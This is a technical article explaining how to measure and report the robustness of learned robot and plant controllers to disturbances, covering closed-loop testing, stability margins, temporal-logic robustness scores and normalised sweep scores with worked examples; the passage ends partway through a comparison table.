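# Measuring and reporting how well learned controllers withstand disturbance

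## What is tested when a learned controller is disturbed

A learned controller, also called a policy, is a trained rule, usually a neural network, that turns a machine's sensor readings into its next action. Learned controllers keep legged robots upright, steer simulated cars and adjust the magnets of experimental fusion devices. In use, a machine meets conditions that differ from those its designers chose for training, such as a shove, a drifting sensor, a delayed computer response or a heavier load than expected. Robustness testing imposes such disturbances deliberately and measures their effects.

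### The loop and the episode

Control engineers call the system being controlled, such as a robot, vehicle or reactor, the plant. Sensors measure the plant, the controller computes a command, actuators carry it out, and the sensors measure the changed plant, in a repeating cycle called the closed loop. An error that enters the loop may shrink on each pass as the controller responds to it, or it may grow.

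In *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026) simulated a 15 kg four-legged robot with this kind of control loop. Their policy runs 100 times a second. Each time, it takes in 54 numbers, such as joint angles and body velocity, and outputs 25 commands, such as where the feet should land. Conventional control software runs five times as fast and turns the commands into joint torques.

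Each test is an episode, which is one run of the controller from start to finish. Here the robot trots forward for at least three gait cycles, is pushed, and then has to stay up for 5.5 seconds. It fails if its body presses on anything with more than 1 newton of force, rolls past 0.8 radians (about 46°) or pitches past 1.0 radian (about 57°). The researchers also ran episodes without a push, called the nominal condition. Every controller they compared completed all of these, so the failures in the other episodes came from the pushes rather than from an inability to walk.

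### Why recorded data cannot stand in for the loop

Open-loop evaluation feeds a controller measurements recorded from an expert at work and scores how far its output differs from the expert's. This takes much less effort than testing in a closed loop, but the recording doesn't respond to the controller's output. If a driving policy steers slightly left, the next recorded frame still shows the car where the expert had it. In a closed loop, the car would now be slightly left, perhaps in a state that the training data do not cover, and the next error would start from there.

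*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers a controller that learns only from an expert's recordings, on a plant where the effects of a perturbation die out exponentially fast. It proves that even then, there are problems where every smooth, deterministic imitator makes larger errors in execution than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This is a worst-case result. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this growth in error, as can imitators whose expert data spread widely enough over the possible states. Even so, no general factor converts error on the expert's data into closed-loop error.

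Driving research shows the same gap. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for seven planners and found a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance from the recorded path and closed-loop driving score, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few planners. The planner with the smallest distance had the second-lowest driving score. Newer open-loop scores, which count collisions and progress along the route, predicted closed-loop scores far better, with a correlation of 0.90 over eight planners. One very cautious planner still dropped from third place to fifth in closed loop, because the simulator penalised slow driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, treats such scores only as proxy evidence and notes that they often penalise valid alternatives to what the expert did, and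 that recorded traffic does not react. When people share the task, their goals may also shift in response to the robot, which *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) lists among the reasons why replayed human behaviour misleads.

The most awkward case for disturbance testing comes from *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026). Malili trained simulated robot arms on human demonstrations with artificial noise added to the object's position reading, and the policies learned to discount that reading. On a pick-and-place task, one type of policy trained with 24 mm of noise showed only about 9% of the normal response to a change in the reading, measured on recorded states. By that measure, the policy looks almost immune to bad sensing. But in closed loop with perfect readings, it succeeded in only 22% of episodes, compared with 100% for the policy trained without noise.

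In all 15 policies that passed Malili's checks, a lasting offset in the reading of the object's position had more effect in closed loop than the recorded states had suggested. This is because a human demonstrator steers the arm toward the object in the recordings, so the arm's position indicates where the object is, and the policy can rely on that instead of the reading. When the policy moves the arm, the arm's position reflects only where the policy has been heading. If the reading is off by a centimetre, the arm drifts toward the wrong spot, and its position then agrees with the wrong reading. Training noise and discounting rise together in these experiments, so the experiments do not establish which of the two lowers success.

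A learned simulator's prediction error can also mislead about how well a controller trained in it will perform. In *From Forecasting to Feedback*, Shi, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained neural models of the plasma in a tokamak (a doughnut-shaped fusion device), trained a controller inside each model, and then tested the controllers in a physics-based simulator. The most accurate model, with an average error of 0.381, produced a controller that lasted 43% of the run in its worst condition. A model with nearly twice the error produced one that lasted 94% in its worst condition. Each controller failed in only one of six conditions, so the comparison rests on one run from each, and the least accurate model did yield the fewest completed runs. The evidence is thin, but it shows that a more accurate model can produce a controller that fails sooner.

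### Where a disturbance enters

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library for robustness tests, sorts disturbances by where they enter the loop. Its list includes corrupted rewards, which matter only during training because a finished controller no longer learns from rewards. The other entry points all apply to a finished controller.

The first kind of disturbance affects the controller's observations. The test program alters measurements before they reach the controller and leaves the plant unchanged. It may add noise, add a constant bias, or drop readings. Banuş and colleagues added random sensor errors in all their evaluation episodes, up to 0.05 radians in body orientation and 1.5 radians per second in joint velocity.

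A disturbance of the actions alters the command after the controller has issued it, for example by adding noise to a motor, capping its force, or dropping the command entirely. *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping in Lunar Gravity* (2026) describes a test that briefly cuts off the policy's commands to the joints at a random moment to imitate a computer failure.

Two kinds of disturbance act on the plant. A change in mass, friction or gravity alters how the plant responds to every later command; *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of lengthening a simulated robot's torso by two thirds. An external force changes the plant's state but not its physics. Researchers report pushes in different units, which must be converted before they can be compared. *Teaching a Robot Dog New Tricks* (2026) uses forces of up to 300 newtons for 0.1 to 0.2 seconds,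 whereas Banuş and colleagues instantly add up to 5 metres per second to the body's velocity. Since force × duration = mass × change in velocity, a jump of 1 metre per second for Banuş and colleagues' 15 kg robot corresponds to 75 newtons over 0.2 seconds. They tested their controller with both kinds of push and found similar survival trends, but they did not test other durations or pushes that spin the body.

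Of the places where a disturbance can enter the control loop, timing is the easiest for simulations to leave out. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) distinguishes observation delay, where the controller acts on the plant's state from some steps earlier, from action delay, where a command takes effect some steps late. Even a small delay of either kind can destabilise an otherwise stable loop. Many simulators pause the physics while the controller computes, so computation adds no delay.

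*Homeward* (2026) tested robot policies that work from camera images by adding a quarter-second delay in two ways. When the robot held its pose until the computation finished, the results for one variant of the method, tested with a moving camera, changed by at most 3.3 points. When the robot kept moving and acted on observations a quarter of a second old, every policy lost between 15 and 70 points. The length of a delay therefore describes the test only if the reader also knows what the robot does during it. Real delays are long enough to matter. *Reflex* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a humanoid robot to catch thrown boxes, measured a median delay of 69 milliseconds from camera to command on the real machine. That is more than three of the controller's 20-millisecond steps and longer than the 20 to 60 milliseconds of delay used in training.

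Finally, a test can change the scene or the goal. Dimmer light, blur or a shifted camera changes only the images that reach the controller. Moving the target object also changes the task, so a poor result may mean that the new task is harder.

At any of these points the disturbance also has a pattern in time. A random disturbance is drawn from a stated probability distribution. How often it is drawn matters, because noise that changes at every step partly averages out, while an offset drawn once per episode lasts the whole run. A fixed disturbance has the same stated value each time, such as friction at half its normal level. A time-varying disturbance follows a schedule. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) applied random noise, steps, short impulses, and sawtooth and triangle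 waves to a simulated cart that balances a pole. Even a very large impulse in the measurements, lasting two steps, did little harm, but a repeating sawtooth in the same measurements soon made the controllers fail.

An adversarial disturbance is one that an algorithm chooses, within a size limit, to worsen the performance of the particular controller being tested. Random sampling may never produce such a disturbance, and finding one is a separate search problem.

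Chen and colleagues define each disturbance by its entry point, the quantity it alters, its mode (such as random or adversarial), its size, how often the test redraws it, any schedule it follows, and the seed of the random number generator. Another laboratory needs all of these to repeat the test.

### Four outcomes that "robust" can mean

Papers use "robust" for at least four properties, so a tester has to decide which to measure. Performance under disturbance is how well the controller does its task while the disturbance acts, for example how closely it follows a commanded speed. Survival means that the episode ends without a failure such as a fall. Recovery means that the plant returns to within a stated tolerance after the disturbance, which requires a rule for when a return counts. Compliance with safety limits means that forces, joint angles or distances stay within set bounds throughout.

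A controller has one of these properties without another often enough that each needs its own measurement. Banuş and colleagues count a robot as having survived even if it ends up standing still and facing the wrong way, and they state that survival does not establish a return to the commanded motion. The lunar jumping study measures recovery directly. From a random orientation in mid-flight, the simulated robot took a median of 0.7 seconds to come within 5° of its normal tilt. The study counts crashes in a separate experiment.

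In *Energy-Based Policy Orchestration*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a trade-off between accuracy and survival. They trained two controllers for the same simulated humanoid, one of them with stronger pushes and loads on the wrists. That controller survived more, while the other followed commands more accurately. They then wrote software that switches between the two based on a predicted chance of staying up and a predicted accuracy. When they removed the first prediction, tracking error without pushes did not change, but survival of a sudden push of 3 metres per second fell from 96.4% to 78.9%, a drop that tracking error alone would not have shown.

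A controller can also exceed its safety limits without a drop in its task score. In one test by Chen and colleagues, two controllers scored equally well at opening a simulated drawer, but one stayed within its allowance for straining the joints in 84% of episodes and the other in none.

Combining the measures can also make a controller look better than it is. Shi and colleagues average tracking error over completed episodes only, because runs that end at different times are not comparable, and they report the number of completed episodes alongside the average. Without that number, a controller that failed in every hard condition would still score well if it tracked well in the easy ones.

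### Two gains and one push

A plant with a single number for its state is enough to show how far the choice of test decides the result. Let x be the distance from a target, u the command and w the disturbance:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Without control, an error x grows by 20% per step. The controller applies a correction proportional to the error, u = −Kx, where K is the gain. Between disturbances, the error is then multiplied by 1.2 − K at each step. With K = 0.4 the factor is 0.8, and after a single disturbance of size 1 the error falls below 0.1 in 11 steps. With K = 0.7 the factor is 0.5 and the error takes 4 steps, so the higher gain looks better.

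If each measurement arrives one step late, then u(t) = −Kx(t−1) and the error follows x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − Kx(t−1). Substituting x(t) = zᵗ gives z² − 1.2z + K = 0, whose roots are complex with magnitude √K for both gains. The error therefore oscillates, and its envelope is multiplied at each step by about 0.63 for K = 0.4 and 0.84 for K = 0.7. With the delay, the error shrinks faster under K = 0.4, which reverses the ranking found without it.

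| Disturbance and outcome | K = 0.4 | K = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit push: steps until the error stays below 0.1 | 11 | 4 |
| Same push, measurement one step late: steps until the error stays below 0.1 | 7 | 14 |
| Unit push, no delay: largest command | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Random push at every step: typical error | 1.67 | 1.15 |
| Random measurement noise at every step: typical error | 0.67 | 0.81 |

The last two rows give the long-run standard deviation of x, without delay, when the random input has a standard deviation of 1. The higher gain does better against random pushes but worse against sensor noise, because it also multiplies the noise. The comparison depends as much on which outcome is measured as on where the disturbance enters. If the actuator had a safety limit of 0.5, only the gain that recovers faster from an undelayed push would break it. In the delayed case with K = 0.7, the error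 falls below 0.1 at step 3, then reaches almost 0.6 in the opposite direction and settles only at step 14. A test that ended when the error first fell below 0.1 would miss this swing and record recovery at step 3.

When measurements arrive promptly, K = 0.7 is more robust than K = 0.4 to a single push, as judged by recovery time. K = 0.4 can be more robust if the measurement delay, the point where the disturbance enters, or the outcome changes. A claim that a controller is robust can therefore be checked only if it names the disturbance and the outcome.

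## Mathematical analysis of robustness

The loop with gains 0.4 and 0.7 is simple enough to solve by hand, and the calculations above covered a single push, random noise and a one-step delay. Analysis can also bound the response to every disturbance in a stated class, including ones nobody would think to simulate. The bound holds for a set of equations, so its usefulness for a real machine depends on how well they describe the machine.

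### Disturbance gain

The energy of a signal is the sum of the squares of its values over time. The disturbance gain is the largest ratio of error energy to disturbance energy that any disturbance can produce. Control engineers usually quote the square root of this ratio, which compares the sizes of the two signals. A gain of 5 then means that no disturbance can produce an error more than five times its size. The energy ratio would be 25, so a published gain should come with its definition.

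Without delay, the error in the two-gain example follows x(t+1) = ax(t) + w(t), with a = 0.8 for K = 0.4 and a = 0.5 for K = 0.7. The error starts at zero, so shifting it by one step does not change its size. The size of a sum of two signals is also never more than the sum of their sizes. Together these give

size of x ≤ a × (size of x) + (size of w)

and therefore size of x ≤ (size of w) / (1 − a). The disturbance gain is at most 5 for K = 0.4 and at most 2 for K = 0.7. A constant push comes as close to these limits as one likes if it lasts long enough, because a steady push of 1 drives the error up to 5 or 2 and holds it there. The gains are therefore exactly 5 and 2.

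The single unit push from the earlier table produces an error of size 1.67 for K = 0.4 and 1.15 for K = 0.7. Tests that use only single pushes would therefore show an error a third as large as the worst case for the lower gain and a little over half as large for the higher one.

If each measurement arrives one step late, the ratio for a disturbance that oscillates at frequency ω is 1/|z² − 1.2z + K|, with z = e^(iω). Its largest value is still 5 for K = 0.4, but rises from 2 to about 4.8 for K = 0.7. The worst disturbance for K = 0.7 now oscillates about once every eight steps, close to the delayed loop's own frequency of oscillation. A constant push would still give a ratio of 2, so a tester who tried only constant pushes would wrongly conclude that the delay did no harm.

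Some methods train a controller to keep the ratio of cost to disturbance low. This ratio is similar to the gain, which can be calculated for an existing controller if the plant is known exactly.

### Disk margins

Stability margins measure how wrong the plant model may be before the loop becomes unstable, meaning that errors grow without limit. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's response can be multiplied before it becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, in degrees of a full cycle. Both are long established and appear in US aviation regulations, but each allows only one kind of change at a time. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) point out in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* that a loop can have large gain and phase margins and still lose stability under a tiny simultaneous change in gain and phase.

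The disk margin allows for both. In its symmetric form, it multiplies the command entering the plant by a complex number

f = (1 + δ/2) / (1 − δ/2)

where δ is any complex number smaller in magnitude than α. The magnitude of f scales the command, and its angle shifts the command's phase. The disk margin is the largest α for which the loop remains stable whatever δ is. For the two-gain example, it works out as follows.

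| Measure | K = 0.4 | K = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance gain, no delay (lower is better) | 5 | 2 |
| Disturbance gain, measurement one step late | 5 | 4.8 |
| Disk margin, no delay (higher is better) | 0.67 | 1.03 |
| Disk margin, measurement one step late | 0.59 | 0.27 |

With the delay, the two measures rank the controllers differently. K = 0.7 has a slightly lower disturbance gain but is much closer to instability. An actuator 43% stronger than the model assumes would be enough to destabilise that loop. The disk margin of 0.27 guarantees stability only up to an increase of about 30%, because it also allows for a simultaneous phase shift.

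### Bringing a neural network into the proof

These calculations are easy because the controller is a single number. A neural network contains many activation functions, which are curved or kinked functions such as tanh, and no general formula gives the worst case for a loop that contains them. Analysts therefore replace each difficult component with an inequality that it always satisfies. For example, the output w of a tanh unit lies between zero and its input v, so w(v − w) is never negative, and neither is its integral over time. An inequality like this, on the time integral of a quadratic expression in a component's input and output, is called an integral quadratic constraint. Similar constraints describe delays, actuator limits and unmodelled dynamics. Any property that holds for all signals satisfying the constraint also holds for the real component.

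Suppose a small network replaces the proportional controller in the two-gain loop, and the analyst knows only that its correction always lies between 0.4 and 0.7 times the error. Without delay, the next error is then at most 0.8 times the present one plus the disturbance, so the disturbance gain is at most 5 for every network that fits this description. The bound remains 5 even for a network that applies nearly 0.7 times the error almost everywhere, whose true gain may be close to 2. If the analyst can only establish a factor between 0.1 and 0.7, the error might grow by 10% per step, and the analyst cannot derive a bound this way, even if the actual factor never drops below 0.4.

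Junnarkar and colleagues use such constraints to train a network with a guaranteed disk margin. They write the controller as a linear system connected to its activation functions, then search for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that cannot increase along any path the constraints allow. The search is a semidefinite program, a matrix optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably. During training, they alternate this search with ordinary reinforcement learning updates, which raise the reward without accounting for the margin. If the updated network has no Lyapunov function, they replace its weights with those of a nearby controller that has one.

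The simulated test system was a cart carrying a flexible one-metre rod, and the controller measured only the position of the rod's tip. The required disk margin was 0.353, which guarantees at least 3 decibels of gain margin (a factor of about 1.4) and 20° of phase margin. Two networks trained without the requirement reached rewards of about 3000 out of a possible 4000. The certified network reached about 2250, a quarter less, and a linear controller with the same guarantee reached about 1500, half the reward of the unconstrained networks. Each reward is an average of only three training runs. The unconstrained networks may also be more robust than their lack of a certificate suggests, since training did not require them to satisfy the inequalities.

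Often the network is already trained and nobody wants to change it. For such networks, *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) bounds how far the neural loop's output can deviate from that of a reference loop, which has a linear plant and a controller that engineers already trust. Both loops start in the same state and receive the same command, so the deviation starts at zero.

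The loops deviate from each other for two reasons. The network may give a different command from the reference controller in the same state, which is its training error. The two plants may also reach different states, to which the network responds differently. The method handles this second part with the mean value theorem, by which the change in the network's output between two states equals its slope at some point between them multiplied by the distance between them. This allows the network's nonlinear response to be treated as a slope that varies within known limits, and integral quadratic constraints cover the remaining uncertainty. The analysis gives an upper bound on the size of the deviation relative to the signals in the reference loop. A second bound limits the largest deviation at any moment, and a designer can use it to draw an envelope around the reference path.

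For a robot arm with a single joint and a network of 13 hidden neurons, the bound was 0.04009, so the size of the deviation in the arm's angle stays below about 4% of the combined size of the commanded angle and the reference angle. The constraint on gravity's nonlinear pull holds for angles within 90° of rest, where the term θ − sin θ is at most 0.364 times θ. At 180° the factor would be 1, so the bound does not cover an arm that swings that far. The bound also measures only closeness to the reference, so if the reference loop recovers slowly from a push, a network that copies it closely will too.

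### Parametric safety margin

A disk margin describes model error as an abstract factor on the command, but an engineer is more likely to know that a payload may vary by 20% or that a spring softens with age. *Figures of Merit for Control Verification*, by Crespo, Kenny and Giesy at NASA's Langley Research Center, develops a measure based on such physical parameters. It starts from the nominal values of the uncertain parameters and a list of requirements, such as a limit on settling time. The analyst places a box around the nominal point, with sides that reflect the parameters' relative uncertainties, and enlarges it in proportion until it touches a combination of values at which some requirement fails. The size of the box at that point is the parametric safety margin. A negative margin means that the controller fails a requirement even at the nominal values.

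Engineers can also use the point where the box touches the failure region to identify which combination of changes to worry about. The method needs only a simulation that returns a value for each requirement, so it works as easily on a neural controller as on a linear one.

Crespo and colleagues applied it to eleven controllers that other researchers had designed for a benchmark with two masses joined by a spring. Six quantities were uncertain: both masses, two spring constants, the actuator's lag and the overall loop gain. The loop had to be stable, settle to within 0.1 of its target 15 seconds after an impulse, and keep its command between −1 and 1. Only three of the eleven met all the requirements at the nominal values.

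The controller with by far the largest classical margins, 15.1 decibels and 57.2°, broke the limit on the command, and the search found no parameter values at which it would have complied. Considering stability alone, a controller with margins of only 6.0 decibels and 34.2° tolerated larger parameter changes, with a parametric margin of 0.754 against 0.562. Classical margins do not depend on how the physical parameters enter the plant, so they can rank controllers wrongly when those parameters vary.

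The best compromise among the eleven designs had an overall margin of 0.038. Given the proportions of the box, this allows each mass to change by about 1.9%, the main spring by 2.3% and the loop gain by 0.9%, all at once and in the worst combination. The settling requirement set this small tolerance. The same controller could take changes more than eleven times as large before it became unstable.

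Since the box contains no failures, the probability that the parameters fall outside it is an upper limit on the probability of failure. Calculating this limit takes little computation even when failures are rare, whereas random simulation needs more runs to find a failure as failures become rarer. Both the margin and the limit depend on the search having found the nearest failure. If it stops at a more distant one, the box is too large and the margin too optimistic. Crespo and colleagues suggest testing sample points inside the finished box and restarting the search from any that fail, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

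### Specification robustness

Another family of measures scores a single run, simulated or real, against a written requirement. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for such requirements, builds them from predicates (inequalities on measured signals) and words such as "and", "always" and "eventually", with time intervals where needed. Specification robustness is a signed number calculated using four rules.

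| Part of the requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| Predicate, such as "height is at least 0.2 m" | Measured value minus the threshold |
| A and B | The smaller of the two scores |
| Always A, during an interval | The smallest score of A in the interval |
| Eventually A, during an interval | The largest score of A in the interval |

"Or" takes the larger of two scores, and "not" reverses the sign. A positive result means the run satisfies the whole requirement, a negative result means the run violates it, and zero is inconclusive.

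Suppose a pushed robot must always keep its body at least 0.2 metres high and must eventually bring its speed error below 0.1 metres per second, within 5 seconds. If its lowest height is 0.26 metres and its smallest speed error is 0.07 metres per second, the two parts score 0.06 and 0.03, and the run gets the lower score, 0.03. "Eventually" requires the condition to hold at only one moment, so the delayed loop with K = 0.7 would satisfy "eventually the error is below 0.1" before its large swing back. A lasting return requires "eventually always". Researchers have also defined scores for how soon a requirement holds again after a violation and how long it then continues to hold.

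When a requirement sets a threshold on one signal, a run with a positive score still satisfies it if every value in the recorded signal changes by less than the score. The score does not measure how large a disturbance the loop can tolerate. In the two-gain example without delay, if the requirement is that the error always stays within 1, an undisturbed run scores 1 with either gain. But a disturbance of at most d per step can push the error to 5d with K = 0.4 and only to 2d with K = 0.7, so the first loop tolerates disturbances of up to 0.2 per step and the second up to 0.5. Establishing robustness to disturbance therefore requires either scores from disturbed runs or a nominal score combined with the gain from disturbance to error.

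### Units and scaling

The robot above scored 0.03 because 0.03 is less than 0.06, although one number is a speed and the other a height. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) illustrates the problem with a robot whose position, between 0 and 10, must exceed 5 and whose battery level, between 0 and 100, must exceed 30. At position 6, the position predicate scores 1. The battery predicate scores 50 when the level is 80 and 1 when it is 31. The overall score is the smaller of the two, so it is 1 in both cases and does not show that the battery in the second case is barely above its limit.

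Their remedy amounts to dividing each margin by the range of its signal.

| State | Position margin | Battery margin | Raw score | Score after dividing by range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 6, battery 31 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Position 6, battery 80 | 1 | 50 | 1 | 0.1 |

The scaled scores differ by a factor of ten, and the battery correctly sets the lower one. The scores also depend on the chosen ranges, so laboratories have to publish the ranges with them. If one laboratory gives the robot a range of 0 to 10 and another a range of 0 to 100, the same run will score differently.

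Another way to scale margins is to apply the function tanh to each one, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bortolussi, Gallo and colleagues, 2022) uses tanh to keep a few enormous values from dominating when training a program to predict scores. The signals in the paper mostly lie between −3 and 3. A signal in that range fails both a requirement to exceed 10 and a requirement to exceed 10 million, but the raw scores differ by a factor of about a million. After tanh, both scores are almost exactly −1.

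That helps when training a predictor but is less helpful for reporting a safety margin, because tanh flattens large positive margins in the same way. A battery 5 points above its limit scores 0.9999 and one 50 points above it scores 1.0000, so a test in which the margin fell from 50 to 5 would seem to show no loss. Tanh does not solve the problem of units either. It preserves order, so the smaller of two margins remains the smaller, and the robot at position 6 scores 0.76 whether its battery is at 31 or 80. The score also changes with the unit. A clearance of 0.05 metres scores 0.05, but the same clearance written as 50 millimetres scores 1. Dividing by the range first avoids both problems, because the margins then lie between −1 and 1, where tanh still separates them.

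### Brief and lasting violations

Under the rules for "always" and "eventually", a run's score depends on only one moment. *Control Synthesis using Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Integral and Derivative Predicates* (Buyukkocak, Aksaray and Yazıcıoğlu, 2021) compares two signals that must eventually reach 1. One stays above 1 for much longer than the other, but both have the same score. With "always", a run that breaks a limit by 0.1 scores −0.1 whether it does so for one step or the whole run.

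The usual solution is to average over time. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2016) replaces the minimum in "always" with a plain average. This makes the score easier to optimise, but its sign no longer shows whether the run complied. For example, a run with nine steps at a margin of 0.5 and one at −1 averages 0.35, although it violated the requirement.

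To get around this, Lindemann and Dimarogonas add the requirement as a hard constraint when they use the average to plan. In their example, a pump must keep a tank's water level at or above 1 during two periods. The plan that maximised the average had a summed margin of 5.12, compared with 3.01 for the plan that maximised the minimum. But its worst-case margin was 0, compared with 0.215 for the other plan, so a slight drop in level at the wrong moment would break the requirement. They suggest that the minimum may suit safety-critical systems better.

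Mehdipour and colleagues designed an average that keeps the correct sign. For "always", if every step has a positive margin, the score is the geometric mean of the margins after adding 1 to each, minus 1. If any step fails, the score is the average margin, with positive margins counted as zero. In one of their examples, two signals have the same minimum margin of 0.1, but one is close to the limit only briefly. The new score is 0.41 for that signal and 0.1 for the other.

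However, the average no longer measures the signal's distance from violating the requirement. The signal that scores 0.41 has a margin of only 0.1 at one moment, so a change of 0.2 then would break the requirement. The average also trades the depth of a violation against its duration, as three runs of ten steps show.

| Run | Minimum | Sign-preserving average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 beyond the limit for one step | −0.1 | −0.01 |
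| 0.1 beyond the limit for all ten steps | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1.0 beyond the limit for one step | −1.0 | −0.1 |

Treating the last two runs as equal may be reasonable if the limit is on motor temperature, but the last run is much worse if the limit is on distance to a person.

Mehdipour and colleagues also tested whether plans that do well on their average-based score hold up better under noise. A simulated robot had to visit two regions, each within a set time, and random noise was added to its planned commands in 100 simulations at various noise levels. Plans that maximised the average-based score failed in 41% of cases, compared with 58% for plans that maximised a smooth approximation of the standard score. The task favours the average-based score, because a robot that stays longer in a region is more likely to be there at some point despite the noise. The commands were also fixed in advance,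 so the experiment tested plans and not controllers that respond to what they sense.

Buyukkocak and colleagues change the requirement rather than the scoring rules. They allow a predicate to contain an integral over time, such as the distance travelled in the last ten seconds. An engineer who cares about how long a motor runs hot can then set a limit on accumulated excess heat as well as one on peak temperature. The scores for both limits keep a reliable sign, and a reader can see from the requirement whether it limits depth or duration.

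### What a proof assumes

Unlike a specification score, which describes a run that took place, disturbance gains and certified margins cover runs that have not been performed, but only if the assumptions of the proof hold.

The first assumption concerns the model. Junnarkar and colleagues trained their network on a simulated rod that bends but computed the certificate for a rigid one, to show that a simple model can be used for the certificate and a detailed one for training. A margin is partly meant to absorb such differences, but the guarantee applies to the bending rod only if a separate calculation or measurement shows that bending changes the plant by less than the certified margin allows.

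A proof also covers only the disturbances in its stated class. The disk margin concerns changes to the command on its way into the plant. A constant sensor offset doesn't affect the stability of the two-gain loop, so it doesn't change the loop's disk margin. Yet with an offset of 1 and no delay, the loop settles 2 units from its target with K = 0.4 and 1.4 units from it with K = 0.7. An offset in an object's position reading also misled Malili's robot arms. Assessing the effect of sensor offsets requires calculating a gain from that input or testing for it.

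Certified margins are also conservative. Each inequality that replaces a component allows behaviour that the component never shows, and the proof has to cover all of it. A certified margin is therefore a lower bound on the true margin, and a failed attempt at certification is not evidence that the controller is fragile. This also makes it hard to compare controllers by their certified margins. A network with a certified margin of 0.2 may be more robust than one with a certified margin of 0.3, because the inequalities may fit it less closely.

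Finally, a controller's size limits whether it can have such a proof. The certified network on the cart had 16 activation units, and the one on the robot arm had 13. In the method of Junnarkar and colleagues, each unit adds a row and a column to the matrix inequality, so a network with hundreds of units needs matrices with hundreds of rows. Training has to solve a problem of that size again after every update. Each unit also adds another inequality with its own slack.

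## Turning a disturbance sweep into a normalised score

Testers can still run controllers that are too large for such proofs. In a disturbance sweep, they choose one kind of disturbance, increase its size in steps called severity levels, and run a batch of episodes at each level. Plotting the average result against severity gives the disturbance curve. Most papers then reduce the curve to a single number, and the way they calculate it can determine which of two controllers looks more robust.

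### A sweep of 60 pushes

Banuş and colleagues pushed their four-legged robot in six directions (forward, backward, left, right, up and down) at ten magnitudes, from 0.5 to 5.0 metres per second in steps of 0.5. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 60 combinations, or cells. Survival again means staying up for 5.5 seconds after the push. The ten survival percentages for one direction form a disturbance curve.

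The researchers trained their controller three times from different random seeds and ran each version through all 6,000 episodes. They also ran a conventional controller through the same episodes once. It plans the forces at the feet with a simplified model of the robot instead of a learned policy.

Their first summary, the grid score, is the plain average over the cells:

grid score = (sum of the 60 survival percentages) / 60

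The learned controller scored 77.29% and the conventional one 50.35%. Every cell has the same weight, so the score is the chance of surviving a push drawn at random from the 60 tested. The score excludes undisturbed episodes.

The second summary is the survival threshold, the push at which half the episodes fail. It usually falls between two tested magnitudes, so the researchers draw a straight line between them. If survival is S₁ at magnitude m₁, just above half, and S₂ at the next magnitude m₂, just below half, then

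threshold = m₁ + (m₂ − m₁) × (S₁ − 50) / (S₁ − S₂)

For example, survival of 60% at 4.0 metres per second and 35% at 4.5 would give a threshold of 4.2. For pushes to the left, the conventional controller had a threshold of 2.26 metres per second and the learned one had a threshold of 4.19. For pushes to the right, the thresholds were 1.96 and 3.80.

The learned controller had no measured threshold for backward pushes, because it still survived 70.3% of episodes at 5.0 metres per second, the largest push in the grid. Banuş and colleagues treat such a curve as censored, meaning that the threshold is known only to be above 5.0. Entering 5.0 as the measured value would understate the controller's tolerance and could hide differences between controllers. In a separate experiment, the researchers retrained the controller with parts of its output fixed and continued the backward pushes until survival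 fell below half. The full controller's threshold was 5.15, and a version that could not adjust its foot forces reached about 5.55. Within the original grid, both would have been reported as "above 5.0". The extra episodes did not count towards the grid score, which would otherwise have covered different pushes for different controllers.

A curve can also cross the halfway line more than once. The researchers use the first downward crossing and show any later ones only in the plotted curve.

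The grid score depends less on chance than the worst-cell survival rate does. A survival rate near 50% measured over 100 episodes has a standard error of 5 percentage points, while the grid score, averaged over 6,000 episodes, has a standard error of at most 0.65 points. The grid score also varies less between training runs. Across the three versions of the learned controller, the standard deviation was 14.7 points in the worst cell (pushes of 4.0 metres per second to the left) and 1.15 points in the grid score.

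Banuş and colleagues call the grid score a secondary summary, not a replacement for the curves or the thresholds, because it depends on the chosen grid. A third controller, which commands the joints directly and was trained with a published general-purpose recipe, scored 54.01%. They say this result describes one configuration and not the limit for controllers of its type, since training it for these particular pushes could raise its score. Their own controller had trained on pushes in the same six directions, up to 3 metres per second, so 36 of the 60 cells lie within its training range. All the evidence comes from simulation on flat ground, and they claim nothing about safety or reliability on a real robot.

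### Six formulas for one curve

Survival percentages already run from 0 to 100. Many tasks instead score an episode by its return, the sum of the rewards collected along the way, which can have any range. Suppose that returns on some task run from 0 to 1000 and that two controllers produce these averages:

| Severity level | 0 (nominal) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 900 | 800 | 650 | 450 | 200 |
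| Controller B | 500 | 480 | 440 | 380 | 300 |

P(s) is the average return at severity s. L and U are the lower and upper anchors, fixed reference values that are the same for every controller (here, L = 0 and U = 1000). The first three rows below give the mean over levels 1 to 4.

| Measure | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw drop (lower is better) | P(0) − P(s) | 375 | 100 |
| Retention ratio | P(s) / P(0) | 0.58 | 0.80 |
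| Anchored score | 100 × (P(s) − L) / (U − L) | 52.5 | 40 |
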